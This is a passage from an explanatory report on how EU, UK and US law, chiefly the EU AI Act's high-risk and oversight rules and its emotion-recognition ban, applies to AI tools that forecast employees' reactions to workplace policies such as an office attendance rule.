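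For the public, one proposal is a system like the registration of clinical trials. A vendor would have to show that its forecasts hold up on data the model has never seen, and publish its methods, known failures and results, favourable or not. Large employers would file a Behavioral Impact Assessment before a major change involving AI. The assessment would set out the predicted psychological effects by role, team structure and vulnerability, and would go to worker representatives. Affected employees would also see the predictions for groups like theirs before the change began.

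Consent is harder to obtain at work than in a laboratory, because an employee may fear that refusing will look disloyal. It also distorts the forecast. Vaid and Whillans warn that people who consent may trust management more or feel more secure in their jobs. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 employees agree, and the simulation correctly predicts that their distress under the attendance rule will average 2.0 out of 7. If the other 600 would average 3.5, the true figure for the firm is

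(400 × 2.0 + 600 × 3.5) ÷ 1,000 = 2.9.

The forecast would be exactly right for everyone in the simulation but 0.9 too low for the firm. Vaid and Whillans would require developers to disclose this limit and show that their results apply to people outside the simulation.

Behavioral Impact Assessments would give worker representatives information that they rarely get now, but an official document full of unvalidated forecasts could also make a bad policy look scientifically sound. It would help to first require evidence that the forecasts are accurate, as Vaid and Whillans do for the vendors, and to let the representatives attach their own predictions.

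### What the EU AI Act requires

These proposals are voluntary. The main binding rules on AI at work in Europe are in the EU AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks. Annex III lists high-risk uses. For employment, point 4(a) covers recruitment and selection. Point 4(b) covers systems intended to make decisions affecting the terms of work-related relationships, promotion or termination, to allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour.

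Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do, which includes watching for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, interpreting the output, and overriding or disregarding it. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements match three of the four conditions for a useful reviewer fairly well. Neither article expressly bars someone who wrote a policy from reviewing the AI's verdict on it.

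Under Article 26(7), employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace. The article does not require employers to consult them, although national law may. Yusifli, a legal scholar, criticises the Act more broadly for treating workplace AI as a product safety issue and neglecting the unequal power between employers and workers.

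None of these duties applies yet to the uses in Annex III. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

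Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or behaviour, such as images of their faces. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Omnibus kept this definition.

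The Commission reads the ban in the same way, so it doesn't cover asking an LLM how staff will feel about a draft, or asking it to sort their written comments by mood, although data protection law still applies to the comments. Inferring their emotions from their faces on a video call while the director announces the attendance rule would be illegal. A firm in the EU that wants to check an emotional forecast will have to ask people how they feel, which is probably the better measure.

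### Whether the Act covers a tool that reads policies

Annex III might apply to an AI assessor even though it judges a document rather than an individual. The first part of point 4(b) concerns decisions about the terms of work, and it doesn't explicitly require the system to evaluate a person.

The most detailed guidance is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission interprets "decisions" broadly, to include those a person formally makes but that rely significantly on an AI system's output. It defines "terms" as elements so basic that one side might not have agreed to the working relationship without them, such as pay, working time and leave. An employee with a two-hour round-trip commute might well have refused a job that required four office days a week. On this reading, an AI system whose assessment largely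 determines the attendance rule could be high-risk.

There are also good arguments that a system that judges policies isn't high-risk. The European Commission excludes day-to-day management, such as the allocation of office space, and nearly all its examples of high-risk systems score, rank or assign individual workers. The closest example in *Employment*, the Commission's page of examples, is a tool that looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements. The Commission places it outside point 4(a) because it doesn't recruit or select anyone. But that tool flags phrases from a list that human experts have approved, which is a much simpler task than judging whether a policy is fair.

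Classification also depends on what the provider, usually the developer, intends the system to be used for. A general chatbot that a director asks about a policy is hard to describe as intended for employment decisions. However, according to datalawgy, in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a provider that presents its system as suitable for almost everything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is taken to intend those uses too. Under Article 25(1)(c) of the Act, an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose can also become the provider itself, with a provider's heavier duties. A firm that built its own "policy approval" assistant on an LLM would run this risk.

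Article 6(3) exempts a listed use from the high-risk label if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished. A tool that lists questions for the staff council might qualify as preparatory, but one that recommends adopting the rule probably wouldn't. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, which would probably rule out simulated employees built from personnel records.

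The Commission's draft explicitly states that a provider can't get a system classified as low-risk simply by requiring human involvement, because the Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight.

The high-risk rules probably do not cover an assessor that only raises concerns, but they might cover one whose verdict decides a basic term of employment. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI general principles* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A firm that is unsure could give notice and appoint a competent reviewer anyway, since neither costs much.

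Whatever the system's classification, any organisation that uses AI professionally must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. A short course on what an assessor can and can't judge would now probably do much to meet the requirement.

### Laws that apply to the policy itself

Other laws apply to the attendance rule whether or not an AI system is used to assess it. A 2002 EU directive gives employees in all but small firms a right to be informed and consulted, through their representatives, on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how work is organised. Forecasting employees' opinions does not meet this requirement.

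In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the employer can't justify the rule. In *Dobson*, a 2021 case about a community nurse whose employer required her to work some weekends, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that tribunals must take account of women's greater share of childcare. A woman with young children could use the same argument against four fixed office days. The firm would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, and an LLM's opinion that the rule is fair would be weak evidence of this. Public bodies must also consider the effects on equality, and can't delegate that duty to software.

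American law has a similar doctrine, disparate impact, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but employees can still bring them. If the director adopted the rule unchanged after the assessor warned her that it would disadvantage mothers most, the employees' lawyers would probably ask to see the conversation, and the warning could matter in court.
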